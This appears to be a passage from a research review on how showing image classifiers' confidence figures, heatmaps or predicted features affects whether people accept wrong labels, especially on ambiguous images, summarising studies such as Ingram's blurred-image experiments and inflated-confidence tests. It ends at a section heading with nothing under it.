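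### How confident classifiers are about ambiguous images

Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues tested this on generated images in *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs*. They started with a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. They added 50 classifiers of different designs, trained on separate portions of the data. Training penalized the image generator when the average of the 50 predictions moved away from 0.5. This pushed the generator toward realistic images for which the classifiers' average prediction favored neither class.

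The team made 5,000 images in each of three runs for three pairs of classes: the digits 8 and 9, dresses and T-shirts, and chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. They then tested ConvNeXt and ViT, two classifiers that had not been used to make the images. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, which analyzes small patches of an image and combines the results, and ViT is a vision transformer, which compares patches across the whole image.

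Their *hubris* score measures how far a classifier's predictions are from 0.5:

hubris = 1 − *e*^(−*D*(classifier) ÷ *D*(uniform))

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares a set of predictions with an ideal set in which every prediction is 0.5. *D*(uniform) is the divergence for predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1. A classifier that always gives 0.5 has a hubris of 0, and one with evenly spread predictions already has a hubris of 0.63. The team also reports the average distance from 0.5, which is easier to interpret. Adding 0.5 to that distance gives the mean model confidence in the table.

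| Generated images | ConvNeXt: mean confidence | ConvNeXt: hubris | ViT: mean confidence | ViT: hubris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Dress or T-shirt | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Pneumonia or normal | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

ConvNeXt was more accurate than ViT on ordinary images (95.4% against 90.6% for the X-rays), but it was also more confident on the ambiguous ones. In the odds model, anyone whose *u* was above 0.02 would accept the label when shown a probability of 0.98. At ViT's lowest average, 0.83, that threshold would rise to 0.17.

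Such a display would do most harm to people who sensibly expect the model to be less accurate on unclear images. Someone who sees that an X-ray is unclear and lowers *a* to 0.6 might reject ConvNeXt's label if no probability were shown, but would accept it after seeing the 0.99. The display makes no difference to people who know that ConvNeXt is right on 95% of X-rays and assume the same for an unclear one, because they would accept the label anyway.

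These results don't establish that people would find the images ambiguous, since classifiers' predictions determined which images qualified. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that human labels could help validate the images, particularly the X-rays. The fifty predictions for an image can also average 0.5 either because every classifier is unsure or because half are certain of one class and half of the other. An image of the second kind might look clear to a person.

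*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used real human disagreement from CIFAR-10H, a dataset with about 51 people's labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. The team trained a standard network, ResNet-50, and adjusted its confidence by temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number before softmax. When they chose that number using majority labels, as developers usually do, the average gap between the model's confidence and the chance that a randomly chosen annotator would agree with its label was 4.3 percentage points. When they used the annotators' full range of answers, the gap fell to 1.5 points. With majority labels, the gap was larger for images on which annotators disagreed more.

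A developer could correctly report good calibration by the usual test, which compares probabilities with majority labels, and still show percentages that are too high for disputed images. In a simulation by Tao and colleagues, annotators split 70 to 30 over one group of examples. Calibrating on majority labels reduced the error measured against those labels from 3.3% to 1.1% but increased the error measured against individual annotators' labels from 6.3% to 9.6%.

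### Training on people's uncertainty

Developers can also train a classifier on people's disagreement. A *soft label* gives each class a share of the probability, so an image that people split 60 to 40 between 4 and 9 would be labeled 0.6 for 4 and 0.4 for 9. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* made such labels for ordinary and ambiguous digits using answers from 480 people, about six per image. Each person answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether the image showed a 0, a 1 and so on up to 9. People disagreed on 81% of the images selected from Ambiguous-MNIST, and their majority answer matched the dataset's original label for only 67%.

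The researchers then trained small networks on different versions of the labels. For the disputed ambiguous digits, LeNet's average confidence was 0.82 with the dataset's original machine-made soft labels, 0.73 with human majority labels and 0.61 with human soft labels. If a display showed these figures, a person would accept the label when *u* is above 0.18, 0.27 and 0.39 respectively. But the averages come from the last stages of training, so a finished classifier might show different figures for new images.

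Results on new images support the same conclusion. On disputed test images from Ambiguous-MNIST, the divergence between LeNet's probabilities and people's answers fell from 0.91 to 0.48 when the network was trained on human soft labels instead of majority labels. The network therefore became less certain, while its accuracy rose from 61% to 65%. It's unclear how far this would hold for large networks and photographs.

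### How accurate people assume a model is

Even a well-calibrated percentage can raise or lower acceptance, depending on *a*. People rarely state *a*, so it is hard to measure, but some evidence suggests that it affects behaviour. In a text-based planning task, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people followed AI advice more closely when they were more confident in the AI, and less closely when they were more confident in themselves. Neither kind of confidence detectably changed the effect of the other, which roughly fits a model in which *u* and *a* contribute separately.

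*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on how people judge an AI's confidence when they see only its choices. In the first, 113 people watched another person and a robot decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. The two performed equally well, but people rated the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 and the person's at 46. The gap shrank as people watched more choices.

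Harder images lowered the robot's rated confidence less than the person's. When the pattern became one percentage point fainter, the rating fell by about 0.4 points for the robot and 0.8 for the person. If people's estimates of accuracy change in the same way, *a* may stay too high on ambiguous images, and an honest displayed probability would reduce acceptance of wrong labels.

The fifth experiment, in which participants saw no confidence figures, is the closest to a label-only display. Fifty-two people chose a patch, saw a choice made by either a computer algorithm or another participant, and could then change their answer. The two sources of advice were equally accurate. When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants' odds of switching were about four times as high if it came from the algorithm.

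To test whether beliefs about accuracy cause such differences, Colombatto and Fleming showed 57 people one algorithm that was right 54% of the time and another that was right 79%. They then set both to 65% accuracy. People still rated the previously better algorithm as slightly more confident, 59 to 55. These ratings measure how sure an algorithm seems, so they can't be used as values of *a* in the odds formula. They indicate that an impression of accuracy can persist after performance changes.

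When the task was to name the emotion on a face, people rated the AI and the other person as equally confident overall. They may expect less of AI on tasks that seem subjective. If so, showing 75% could make people less willing to accept "cat" for an animal at dusk but more willing to accept "angry" for an ambiguous face.

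## Experiments that show or hide model information about images

Several teams have tested how class probabilities and other model information affect the way people classify photographs. Most measured accuracy or trust, so readers often have to infer how often people accepted wrong labels.

### Noisy photographs in 16 categories

In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 132 online workers to sort 256 photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. The team distorted the photographs with eight levels of phase noise, from none to severe. Phase noise shifts the wave patterns that make up an image out of line until the outlines disappear. The reference labels came from the original photographs, so even an unrecognisable image had a correct answer.

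Each worker had one of three classifiers as an assistant. Classifier A was less accurate than people working alone, B was about as accurate, and C was more accurate. For 192 of the images, a grid beside the photograph showed all 16 categories in shades of green, with darker shades for higher class probabilities. The workers had no help with the other 64. The workers saw the right answer after every image.

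The workers were more accurate with help than without it, even from classifier A. To check for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations, the team calculated how accurate workers would have been if they had always chosen the classifier's top category. Workers with classifier A beat this baseline. Those with B and C came closer to it, but small differences suggested they weren't simply copying the classifier. When workers had little confidence in their own answers, they were far more accurate than they would have been by always following the classifier.

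The team concluded that there was no automation bias. But people can be more accurate than a classifier and still accept most of its errors. For example, if a classifier labels 70 of 100 images correctly, a person who accepts 65 of those labels and corrects 10 of the 30 wrong ones will be right on 75 images. That person may have accepted the other 20 wrong labels, a wrong-label acceptance of 67%.

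The team also made a more informative comparison, between the workers' results and an estimate of the best possible result. The estimate counted an image as correct if either the person alone or the classifier would have labeled it correctly. The workers came close to this estimate, so they can't often have given up a correct label because the classifier was wrong. However, images that both would get wrong count as errors whatever the person does. Those images probably include many of the most ambiguous ones, and we can't tell from the comparison whether people accepted the classifier's label for them.

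Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest three reasons why the workers relied on the classifiers sensibly: they were good at recognising everyday objects, they had to rate their confidence in each answer, and they learned from feedback how reliable their classifier was. Someone using an app to identify an unfamiliar mushroom would have none of these advantages.

The experiment compared a full display of probabilities with no help. Nobody saw the labels alone, so the experiment measured the combined effect of the labels and the probabilities.

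### The same task with confidence hidden

A year later, the team added the missing comparison in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), using the same 16 categories and eight levels of noise. Each of 135 workers classified 192 images, first alone and then again after seeing the classifier's advice. Sixty-six workers saw the grid with all 16 categories shaded by probability. The other 69 saw only the top category, always in the same shade of green.

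The effect of showing the probabilities depended on the classifier. The team reported changes in odds, which are hard to picture, so the table also shows them as percentages. These percentages are for a hypothetical case in which, without the probabilities, 20% of people would switch answers and 70% of final answers would be right.

| Classifier | Change in odds of switching | 20% would become | Change in odds of a right final answer | 70% would become |
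|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (worse than people) | +56% | 28% | −23% | 64% |
| B (similar to people) | +41% | 26% | No significant change | About 70% |
| C (better than people) | −30% | 15% | +14% | 73% |

With classifier A, people who saw the probabilities changed their answers more often and ended up less accurate. Some of the extra changes were probably to the classifier's wrong labels. With classifier C, people who saw the probabilities changed their answers less often and ended up more accurate, which suggests that they accepted fewer wrong labels.

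This pattern fits the odds model, in which a probability increases acceptance only if it is higher than the accuracy a person already assumes. With feedback after every image, people with classifier A would have learned to assume a low accuracy, so a dark green category could lead them to trust a label they would otherwise have doubted. People with classifier C would have learned to assume a high accuracy, so a pale shade would be a warning.

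The team suggests that classifier A's probabilities may have misled people because A was the worst calibrated of the three. But A was also the least accurate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of poor accuracy. Experiments that inflate or deflate the displayed confidence are better suited to separating the two.

The evidence that the probabilities raised wrong-label acceptance for classifier A is indirect. The switching measure includes moves to any category, and someone who sees several shaded categories might switch to the second or third. The full grid also shows which other categories received some probability, so its effect may differ from that of printing "58%" beside "cat". The analysis adjusted for noise but apparently not for differences between people. Each combination of classifier and display had only 20 to 24 people, so a few unusually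 trusting workers could have influenced the results.

People switched more often as the noise increased. However, the team calculated a single effect of the display for each classifier across all photographs, from undistorted to very noisy, which could hide a larger effect on the unclear ones.

### Plants and animals with percentages

*Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) came closer to isolating the effect of the percentages, because both groups saw the same labels in the same order. Its 201 participants tried to identify 19 plants and 13 animals, choosing from six labels for each photograph. They first chose from a shuffled list without help. They then saw the labels as ranked by AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with the most probable label at the top. For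 102 participants, each label also came with its class probability, shown as a percentage and a coloured bar from red (low) to green (high). The other 99 saw only the ranking.

AlexNet's first label was right for 19 of the 32 images, or 59%. Participants identified 52% of the images correctly after seeing the ranking alone and 57% after seeing it with the percentages. Accuracy rose from 46% to 53% for plants and from 59% to 63% for animals, but the increase for animals wasn't statistically significant. Participants knew less about plants, so the percentages may have helped them more with those images.

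Participants identified an average of about 16.6 images correctly without the percentages and 18.2 with them, but this increase alone doesn't show whether they accepted fewer wrong labels. The table gives two quite different sets of invented figures that both match these totals.

| Display | Right labels accepted (of 19) | Wrong labels corrected (of 13) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking alone | 14.6 | 2.0 | 16.6 |
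| With percentages, first possibility | 17.2 | 1.0 | 18.2 |
| With percentages, second possibility | 14.6 | 3.6 | 18.2 |

Under the first possibility, people follow AlexNet more often, so they correct fewer of its errors but offset this by accepting more of its correct labels. Under the second, the percentages help them catch errors.

The results give some support to the first possibility. Individual accuracy varied less among people who saw the percentages, with a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 9, and their average was close to AlexNet's 59%. Both would happen if more people chose the top label. But both could also have other causes, and the team didn't report how often either group chose AlexNet's top label when it was wrong.

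Showing the percentages did not significantly change participants' average confidence in their own answers. For animals, it made people who said they knew little about them more confident and people who said they knew a lot less confident. The percentages reduced overconfidence, measured as the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, from 5 points to 1, mainly because accuracy rose.

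The experiment didn't separate ambiguous images from clear ones. Participants had trouble naming some plants, but a sharp photograph of a little-known plant isn't ambiguous to a botanist. The group without percentages also saw more than a single label, since its ranked list showed which other labels the classifier ranked highest.

### Wrong labels on blurred images

Ingram, Moreton and colleagues provide the most direct evidence in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (2021), because they recorded whether people accepted each label. Seventy-four people, mostly students at the University of Glasgow, viewed 160 photographs of things such as animals, vehicles and food, each with a label from AlexNet. Half the labels were wrong. To make some images unclear, the team cropped and blurred half of the correctly labelled photographs and half of the incorrectly labelled ones.

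Each participant used four displays, one for each block of 40 images. The first showed only the label. The second coloured the label red, yellow or green for low, medium or high confidence, and the third added the model's confidence as a percentage. The fourth had a bar graph of the five most probable labels. Participants accepted a label by leaving it in place and rejected it by typing over it. The table shows how often they accepted labels, averaged over the four displays.

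| Image | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 87% | 7% |
| Cropped and blurred | 60% | 31% |

People were almost five times as likely to accept a wrong label on an unclear image as on a clear one, but they still accepted right labels on unclear images about twice as often as wrong ones. In a 2021 survey by Lopes and colleagues, however, people agreed more with incorrect labels than with correct ones for ambiguous instances. The two results needn't conflict, because a blurred photograph may still show enough to rule out many wrong labels, while the wrong labels in a survey of ambiguous instances might be easy to believe.

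The choice of images could also explain part of the gap between 60% and 31%. Before seeing the labels, participants rated how familiar the contents of each image were. The ratings averaged 41 out of 100 for unclear images that AlexNet had labeled correctly and 30 for those it had mislabeled. Ingram and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have affected acceptance.

This problem is less likely to affect the comparison between displays, because the team rotated the sets of images among the displays. People accepted labels almost equally often with each display.

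| Display | All labels accepted | Average trust (0 to 100) | Chose it as their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | 46.2% | 44.7 | 7% |
| Coloured label | 45.3% | 45.6 | 17% |
| Percentage | 46.2% | 47.5 | 26% |
| Bar graph | 47.3% | 45.3 | 50% |

The displays had a small overall effect on acceptance, but no two of them differed significantly. The team also did not find that the effect of the display depended on whether the label was right or on whether the image was clear. Such an interaction should have appeared if the percentages had made wrong labels much more convincing on unclear images in particular.

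The experiment counts against a large effect on blurred images, but it can't rule out a modest one in either direction. Each person saw only about ten unclear images with wrong labels on each display. The 74 people accepted 31% of these labels, so chance variation in their answers alone gives the difference between two displays a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. An increase or decrease of less than 5 points would be hard to detect, and differences between the images would add further uncertainty.

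Participants' trust ratings and display preferences were also poor guides to whether they accepted a label. Half the participants liked the bar graph best, and they spent about 19 seconds on each image with it, compared with 16 seconds with the label alone. They evidently looked at the extra information, but it didn't noticeably change which labels they accepted. People with a stronger general tendency to trust machines gave slightly higher trust ratings when AlexNet mislabeled an unclear image, but were no more likely to accept its label.

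The task may have made the confidence displays less influential than they would be elsewhere. Participants had to rate the accuracy of every label before deciding whether to keep it, which would encourage them to check it against the picture. AlexNet was also wrong half the time, so they had good reason to doubt it whatever its confidence. But rejecting a label took more effort than keeping it, which may have raised acceptance on all four displays.

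### Two nearly tied options

How a display presents probabilities can matter as much as whether it shows them. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) compared two displays in an experiment that used customer emails, not images. They asked 104 people to match each email to one of eight prepared replies, which an AI had ranked. One group saw a decimal beside each reply, and the other saw a traffic light. No group worked without this information, so the experiment can't show whether either display was better than none.

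Participants knew that the AI's first choice was right 80% of the time. For two of the ten emails, the first choice was wrong and its second was right. The two displays had opposite effects for these two emails.

| AI's first and second choices | Traffic lights | Wrong answers with decimals | Wrong answers with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 2 of 53 (4%) | 8 of 51 (16%) |
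| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 18 of 53 (34%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

The figures in the first row are for the sixth email. The paper calls it the fourth email in one place, but the decimals group also did better on the fourth email (51 of 53 versus 41 of 51). Most of the wrong answers were probably the AI's first choice, but people could also pick one of the other six replies, so these percentages are upper limits on wrong-label acceptance.

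Markus and colleagues suggest that the colours explain the difference. In the first email, the right reply had a red light and the wrong one had a yellow light, which may have steered people away from the right answer. In the second, both replies had yellow lights, so they appeared equally likely and people had to decide for themselves. The decimals always showed one reply as more likely, even when the two values were close.

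The second email is like an ambiguous photograph that a classifier labels "cat, 57%" and "dog, 43%". If people treat the higher number as the answer, exact probabilities could lead them to accept a wrong label that they would question if both labels had the same colour. Ingram and colleagues found no sign of this with images, but their coloured display marked only the chosen label and didn't show when another label was almost as likely.

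Two emails are too few to establish a general rule, especially since one was probably harder than the other. People who saw decimals made far more errors when the AI's first choice led by 0.14 than when it led by 0.26. If the size of the lead had been the main influence, they should have made more errors with the larger lead. The contents of the emails must have mattered as well, and the team didn't vary which emails came with an uncertain recommendation.

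### Heatmaps of what a classifier uses

Designers can also try to show why a classifier chose a label, for example with a heatmap that colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the choice. A common method, Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), calculates how strongly different regions of the image influence the network's score for a label.

In the doctoral thesis *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ingram (2023) followed up the blurred-image experiment by testing Grad-CAM heatmaps. Participants judged labels for 240 photographs using four displays: the label alone, the label with confidence information (a percentage and a bar graph), the label with a heatmap, or all three. Ingram suspected that the classifier's frequent errors in the earlier experiment had cancelled out any gain in trust from showing its confidence. Participants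 in the new experiment therefore used each display once with a classifier that was right 90% of the time and once with one that was right 60% of the time.

None of the additions increased trust in the classifier. Participants reported understanding its decisions better when they saw the heatmap, and they usually preferred the display with the most information. But trust ratings and self-reported understanding don't measure whether people accepted fewer wrong labels, and the experiment didn't separate ambiguous images from clear ones.

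A heatmap also may not help much with ambiguity. Ingram cites a warning from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that knowing which part of an image a network uses doesn't explain what the network does with it. For the dog photographed at dusk, a heatmap for "cat" might highlight the ear. The viewer would learn that the ear mattered, but not whether it looks more like a cat's ear or a dog's. The viewer also couldn't see from the heatmap that "dog" was a close second, as they could from a list of class probabilities.

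### Guessing the wrong label

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested whether heatmaps help people understand a classifier's errors. They showed online workers a photograph with its correct label and told them that an algorithm had misclassified it. The workers then picked the algorithm's wrong label from five options. Heatmaps should make this task easier if they reveal how a classifier processes an image.

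Heatmaps made it harder for workers to guess a model's wrong label in both of the team's experiments, which involved 150 workers altogether. Workers who were shown heatmaps saw five for each photograph, made by three methods. In the first experiment, workers correctly guessed the model's wrong label 81% of the time without heatmaps and 73% of the time with them, but the two conditions used different photographs and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions and separate groups of workers. Accuracy fell from 73% without heatmaps to 63% with them, and differences between the photographs can't explain this loss.

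The team also sorted the classifier's errors by probable cause. The table shows the second experiment's results for the four main types.

| Probable cause of the error | Images | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object resembles another class | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The classifier relied on the background | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The classifier used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
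| The classifier labeled a different object | 20 | 71% | 74% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. Errors caused by resemblance are the most similar to errors on ambiguous images, and people could usually identify them without help. The other four options came at random from ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so the label for something that looked like the object would often have stood out. The heatmaps may have drawn attention away from this overall resemblance and towards particular patches. Shen and Huang also suggest that heatmaps may be least reliable when the classifier has failed, and note that showing five together could have made them less useful.

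These results are a reason for caution about Ingram's finding that heatmaps made people feel they understood the classifier better. The two experiments used different displays and tasks, but they show that researchers need to test whether people who feel they understand a classifier actually do. Neither experiment measured whether people accept wrong labels. Shen and Huang's participants knew from the start that the label was wrong, so they could not accept it by mistake.

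### Features that people can check

A concept bottleneck model first predicts whether an image has certain features, such as stripes on a bird's chest, and then uses only those predictions to choose a label. People can compare the predicted features with the picture. If the model has missed the stripes, someone who can see them has a specific reason to doubt the label, which a confidence of 58% wouldn't provide.

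*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* tested the effect of showing model information, using photographs of two similar birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. Each of 342 participants classified ten birds. One group had no help, another saw the model's label, a third saw the label with six predicted features, and a fourth could also change the features and watch the label update. In the groups with help, two of the ten labels were wrong. Participants never found out whether their answers were correct.

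There were only two species to choose from, so anyone who misidentified a bird that the model had also misidentified chose the model's label. We can therefore use the reported accuracy to estimate how often people accepted wrong labels. For example, people who saw only the label were right for 79% of all birds and 85% of those with right labels. Their accuracy on the birds with wrong labels was therefore about (79 − 0.8 × 85) ÷ 0.2 = 55%, so they accepted about 45% of the wrong labels. The paper directly reports this accuracy for the group with editable features. The estimates for the other groups could be off by 4 or 5 percentage points because of rounding.

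| Display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No help (share who chose the same species as the model) | 74% | About 31% |
| Label alone | 85% | About 45% |
| Label and features | 90% | About 50% |
| Label and editable features | 89% | 40% |

None of the differences between groups was statistically significant for wrong labels, so there is no clear evidence that the features protected people from the model's errors on images. The estimates are also imprecise, because each person saw only two wrong labels, drawn from a pool of four photographs.

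The evidence for a benefit comes from people who used the editable features. Thirty of the 86 people who could edit the features never did. The other 56 had an accuracy of 86% across all ten birds, significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the label. They accepted wrong labels 35% of the time, compared with 40% for all 86. People changed 33% of the features that the model had got wrong but only 5% of those it had got right.

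However, excluding people who ignored the controls makes the comparison less fair. Those who remain may have been more attentive, and the researchers did not exclude similarly inattentive people from the label-only group. They doubt that this explains the whole improvement, because the same exclusion made no difference in a parallel experiment with emails. But extra attention could matter more when people compare unfamiliar birds than when they read an email.

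In the email experiment, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. Those who saw only the label accepted 45% of the wrong labels, and those who also saw features such as "time pressure" accepted 32%, a significant reduction. The reduction didn't appear in the bird experiment, so it can't be assumed to apply to images.

Predicted features can also make people reject correct labels. In the bird experiment, people who saw features they couldn't edit were less likely to follow a correct label when more of the features were wrong. This didn't happen to people who could edit the features, possibly because they could correct one and see that the label stayed the same.

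The researchers chose photographs in which all six features were clearly visible, so the experiment didn't test ambiguous images. The birds were difficult only for people who didn't know the species. If a bird's chest were in shadow, a person couldn't check whether the model was right about the stripes. Features are likely to be least useful for images that are ambiguous because the features are hidden.

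### Effects on wrong-label acceptance

The table lists what each experiment compared and how the extra information affected acceptance of wrong labels.

| Study | Comparison | Ambiguous images separated? | Effect on wrong-label acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Huang, 2020 | Heatmaps or none, for known errors | No, but sorted by cause of error | Not measured |
| Ingram and colleagues, 2021 | Three confidence displays or label alone | Yes, by cropping and blurring | No detectable change |
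| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, 2022 | All class probabilities or no help | By noise level | Unknown, as there was no label-only display |
| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, 2023 | All class probabilities or top label alone | By noise level, but the display's effect is an average | Not reported; probably raised with the weakest classifier and lowered with the strongest |
| Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues, 2023 | Ranked labels with or without percentages | No | Not reported; accuracy rose |
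| Ingram, 2023 | Heatmap, confidence, both or label alone | No | Unknown; trust didn't rise |
| Markus and colleagues, 2026 | Decimals or traffic lights | No images | Decimals probably lowered it for one email and raised it for another, relative to lights |
| *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, 2026 | Predicted features or label alone | No | No significant change for birds; lowered for emails when people couldn't edit the features |

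## Experiments with inflated or deflated confidence

In some experiments, every participant sees a confidence figure, and researchers vary how well it matches the model's accuracy. According to the odds model, raising the figure should make people accept more labels, including wrong ones, and lowering it should make them reject more, including right ones.

### City photographs

In 2024, a team at the National University of Singapore ran two online experiments in which people decided whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone were right about 65% of the time. Each participant chose a city, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their choice. The confidence appeared as a percentage and as a pointer on a coloured bar.

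The AI's answers were scripted, and 70% of them were right in every group. Only the confidence differed, averaging 60% for the underconfident AI, 70% for the well-calibrated one and 80% for the overconfident one. Individual scores were within 15 points of the average.

The first experiment had 126 participants, 42 in each group. They practised on 10 photographs, answered questions about the AI and then classified 30 more. They never learned the right answers, just as people using a classifier outside an experiment often don't.

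The team defined the *misuse rate* as the percentage of tasks in which a participant switched their final decision to the AI's incorrect one. It was 41.3% with the overconfident AI, 28.2% with the well-calibrated AI and 29.6% with the underconfident AI. The AI was wrong on only 9 of the 30 photographs, so these can't be percentages of all the tasks. They may be percentages of those nine, or only of those among the nine where the participant had first chosen a different city. If all nine count, each person switched to about 3.7 wrong labels with the overconfident AI and 2.5 with the well-calibrated one, so adding 10 points to the average confidence led each person to adopt about one more wrong label.

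Unlike wrong-label acceptance, the misuse rate counts only switches, so it is good evidence that the displayed figure changed people's decisions.

Lowering the average from 70% to 60% didn't reduce misuse. However, individual rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 21 points, so the difference between two groups of 42 has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The experiment could easily have missed a modest reduction.

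Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI (26.2%) recognised that it was overconfident. They chose from three descriptions, so about 33% would have been right by guessing. They received no feedback, so their only evidence was how the AI's answers compared with their own.

### Telling people about the miscalibration

For the second experiment, the team recruited another 126 people and told them before the practice photographs whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. The participants were also shown the right answer after each practice photograph, and their own and the AI's overall accuracy when the practice ended. They again got no feedback on the 30 main photographs.

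| AI's average confidence | Misuse rate, not told | Misuse rate, told | Switched to a right label, told | Gain in accuracy, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29.6% | 32.1% | 19.7% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 28.2% | 29.1% | 27.3% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 41.3% | 31.6% | 19.6% | 8.0 points |

With the overconfident AI, the misuse rate fell by about 10 points. But people also switched to fewer of its correct labels, 19.6% compared with 26.8% in the first experiment. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so the gain in accuracy from using the AI did not differ significantly between the experiments.

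The team reported the missed right labels as a *disuse rate*, the percentage of tasks in which people did not switch to the AI's correct answer. It rose from 73.2% to 80.4% with the overconfident AI. The rate must include photographs on which people had already chosen the right city, because otherwise they couldn't have switched often enough to produce the reported gains in accuracy. It therefore doesn't show that people rejected four-fifths of the AI's correct advice, so the table gives the percentage of tasks in which they did switch to the correct answer.

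People who knew that their AI was miscalibrated also trusted it less than people with the well-calibrated AI did. They gave lower ratings to their AI's confidence scores, overall capability and accuracy, although all three AIs were equally accurate. This happened even with the underconfident AI, whose accuracy was higher than its confidence scores.

The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example of an overconfident AI was one with 90% confidence that is right 70% of the time, a 20-point gap that is twice the real one in the experiment. Someone who took the example literally would have discounted the percentages too much. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the feedback, since everyone received both.

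### Learning what the figures mean

People can learn to correct for overconfidence if they find out often enough whether the model was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people watch coloured dots move for one second. Participants then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, and its confidence, and judged whether the AI was correct. They received feedback after each of the 50 trials.

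At first, people with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. People with the less confident "standard" AI accepted 48% of its wrong answers at first and 18% by the end. Most people therefore adapted quickly to inflated confidence. Adapting was harder when high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of people in that condition failed to learn the pattern.

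The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so the animation contained no evidence about whether the AI was right. Participants could succeed only by learning what its confidence meant, which the researchers had made easy. Going by the distributions that Li and Steyvers used to generate the scores, answers shown at 60% were right about 96% of the time with the standard AI but only about 1% of the time with the overconfident AI. In either condition, a person who had learned the pattern could be almost certain whether an answer shown at 60% was right. A real classifier's 60% on an ambiguous photograph leaves far more doubt, and people who use the classifier may never find out whether it was right.

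### Borders that flag low confidence

A group that includes Gene Alarcon of the US Air Force Research Laboratory has studied classifiers that flag their uncertain labels. An early version of the group's task, from 2024, had 23 people check pages of 15 animal photographs, each with a label underneath. A green border meant the algorithm's confidence was at least 80%, and a yellow border meant it was lower. Participants had 18 seconds to correct the wrong labels on each page and lost 25 cents for every label still wrong at the end.

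Each participant worked with four algorithms. Two were right on 14 of the 15 photographs and two on 10. At each level of accuracy, one algorithm put yellow borders on five photographs and the other on only one. The algorithm with low accuracy and only one yellow border therefore displayed at least four wrong labels in green. People performed worst with this algorithm, and significantly worse than with the equally inaccurate one that had five yellow borders. The low score may be partly due to a programming error on one page, where the system marked people as wrong even if they had corrected the labels.

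*Are you sure about that?* (Capiola, Harris and colleagues, 2025), the group's fuller study, again varied confidence and accuracy independently in an image classification task. In most comparisons, people performed worse and took longer with models with high confidence and low accuracy. They also rated these models as less trustworthy, so people can evidently notice that a model is unreliable and still miss more of its errors.

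The green borders may not have made wrong labels more convincing. People had 18 seconds to check 15 photographs, or 1.2 seconds per photograph, and several participants in the early study wrote that they checked the yellow borders first. They may have missed a mislabeled squirrel in a green border because they ran out of time to look at it closely. Someone using an app to identify a single animal is already looking at the photograph, so for them to accept a wrong label, a high percentage would have to change their opinion of what the photograph shows.

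*Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, presented by Harris, Capiola and colleagues in 2025, used the same kind of task to compare two sources of error. The model was supposedly trained to recognise only cats and dogs. One group saw it make errors on cats and dogs, while the other saw it make errors on animals outside its training, such as squirrels. An ordinary classifier might label a squirrel "cat" with high confidence, but this model gave every error a yellow border in both groups.

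| Errors on | Errors corrected, of 5 per page | Time per correction | "I understand how it works" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 4.57 | 9.6 seconds | 2.85 |
| Other animals | 4.25 | 9.1 seconds | 3.18 |

The last column is an average over five questions of that kind. The 130 participants understood the model better when it failed on unfamiliar animals, but they left more of its wrong labels uncorrected, about 15% compared with 9% for cats and dogs. Harris and colleagues suggest that people became complacent when the flags made obvious sense, though they warn that the difference is small and may be due to chance. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how willing they were to rely on the model.

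Some of the wrongly labeled cats and dogs may have been ambiguous. One participant wrote that the model had the most trouble when the lighting, angle or breed made it unclear which animal a photograph showed. People still corrected 91% of the wrong labels, but they had an unusually strong hint. Every wrong label had a yellow border, and participants noticed that yellow labels were often wrong. If a calibrated classifier gave labels 55% confidence, slightly more than half would be right, so replacing them all would create more errors than it fixed.

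### Logic puzzles, rain and loans

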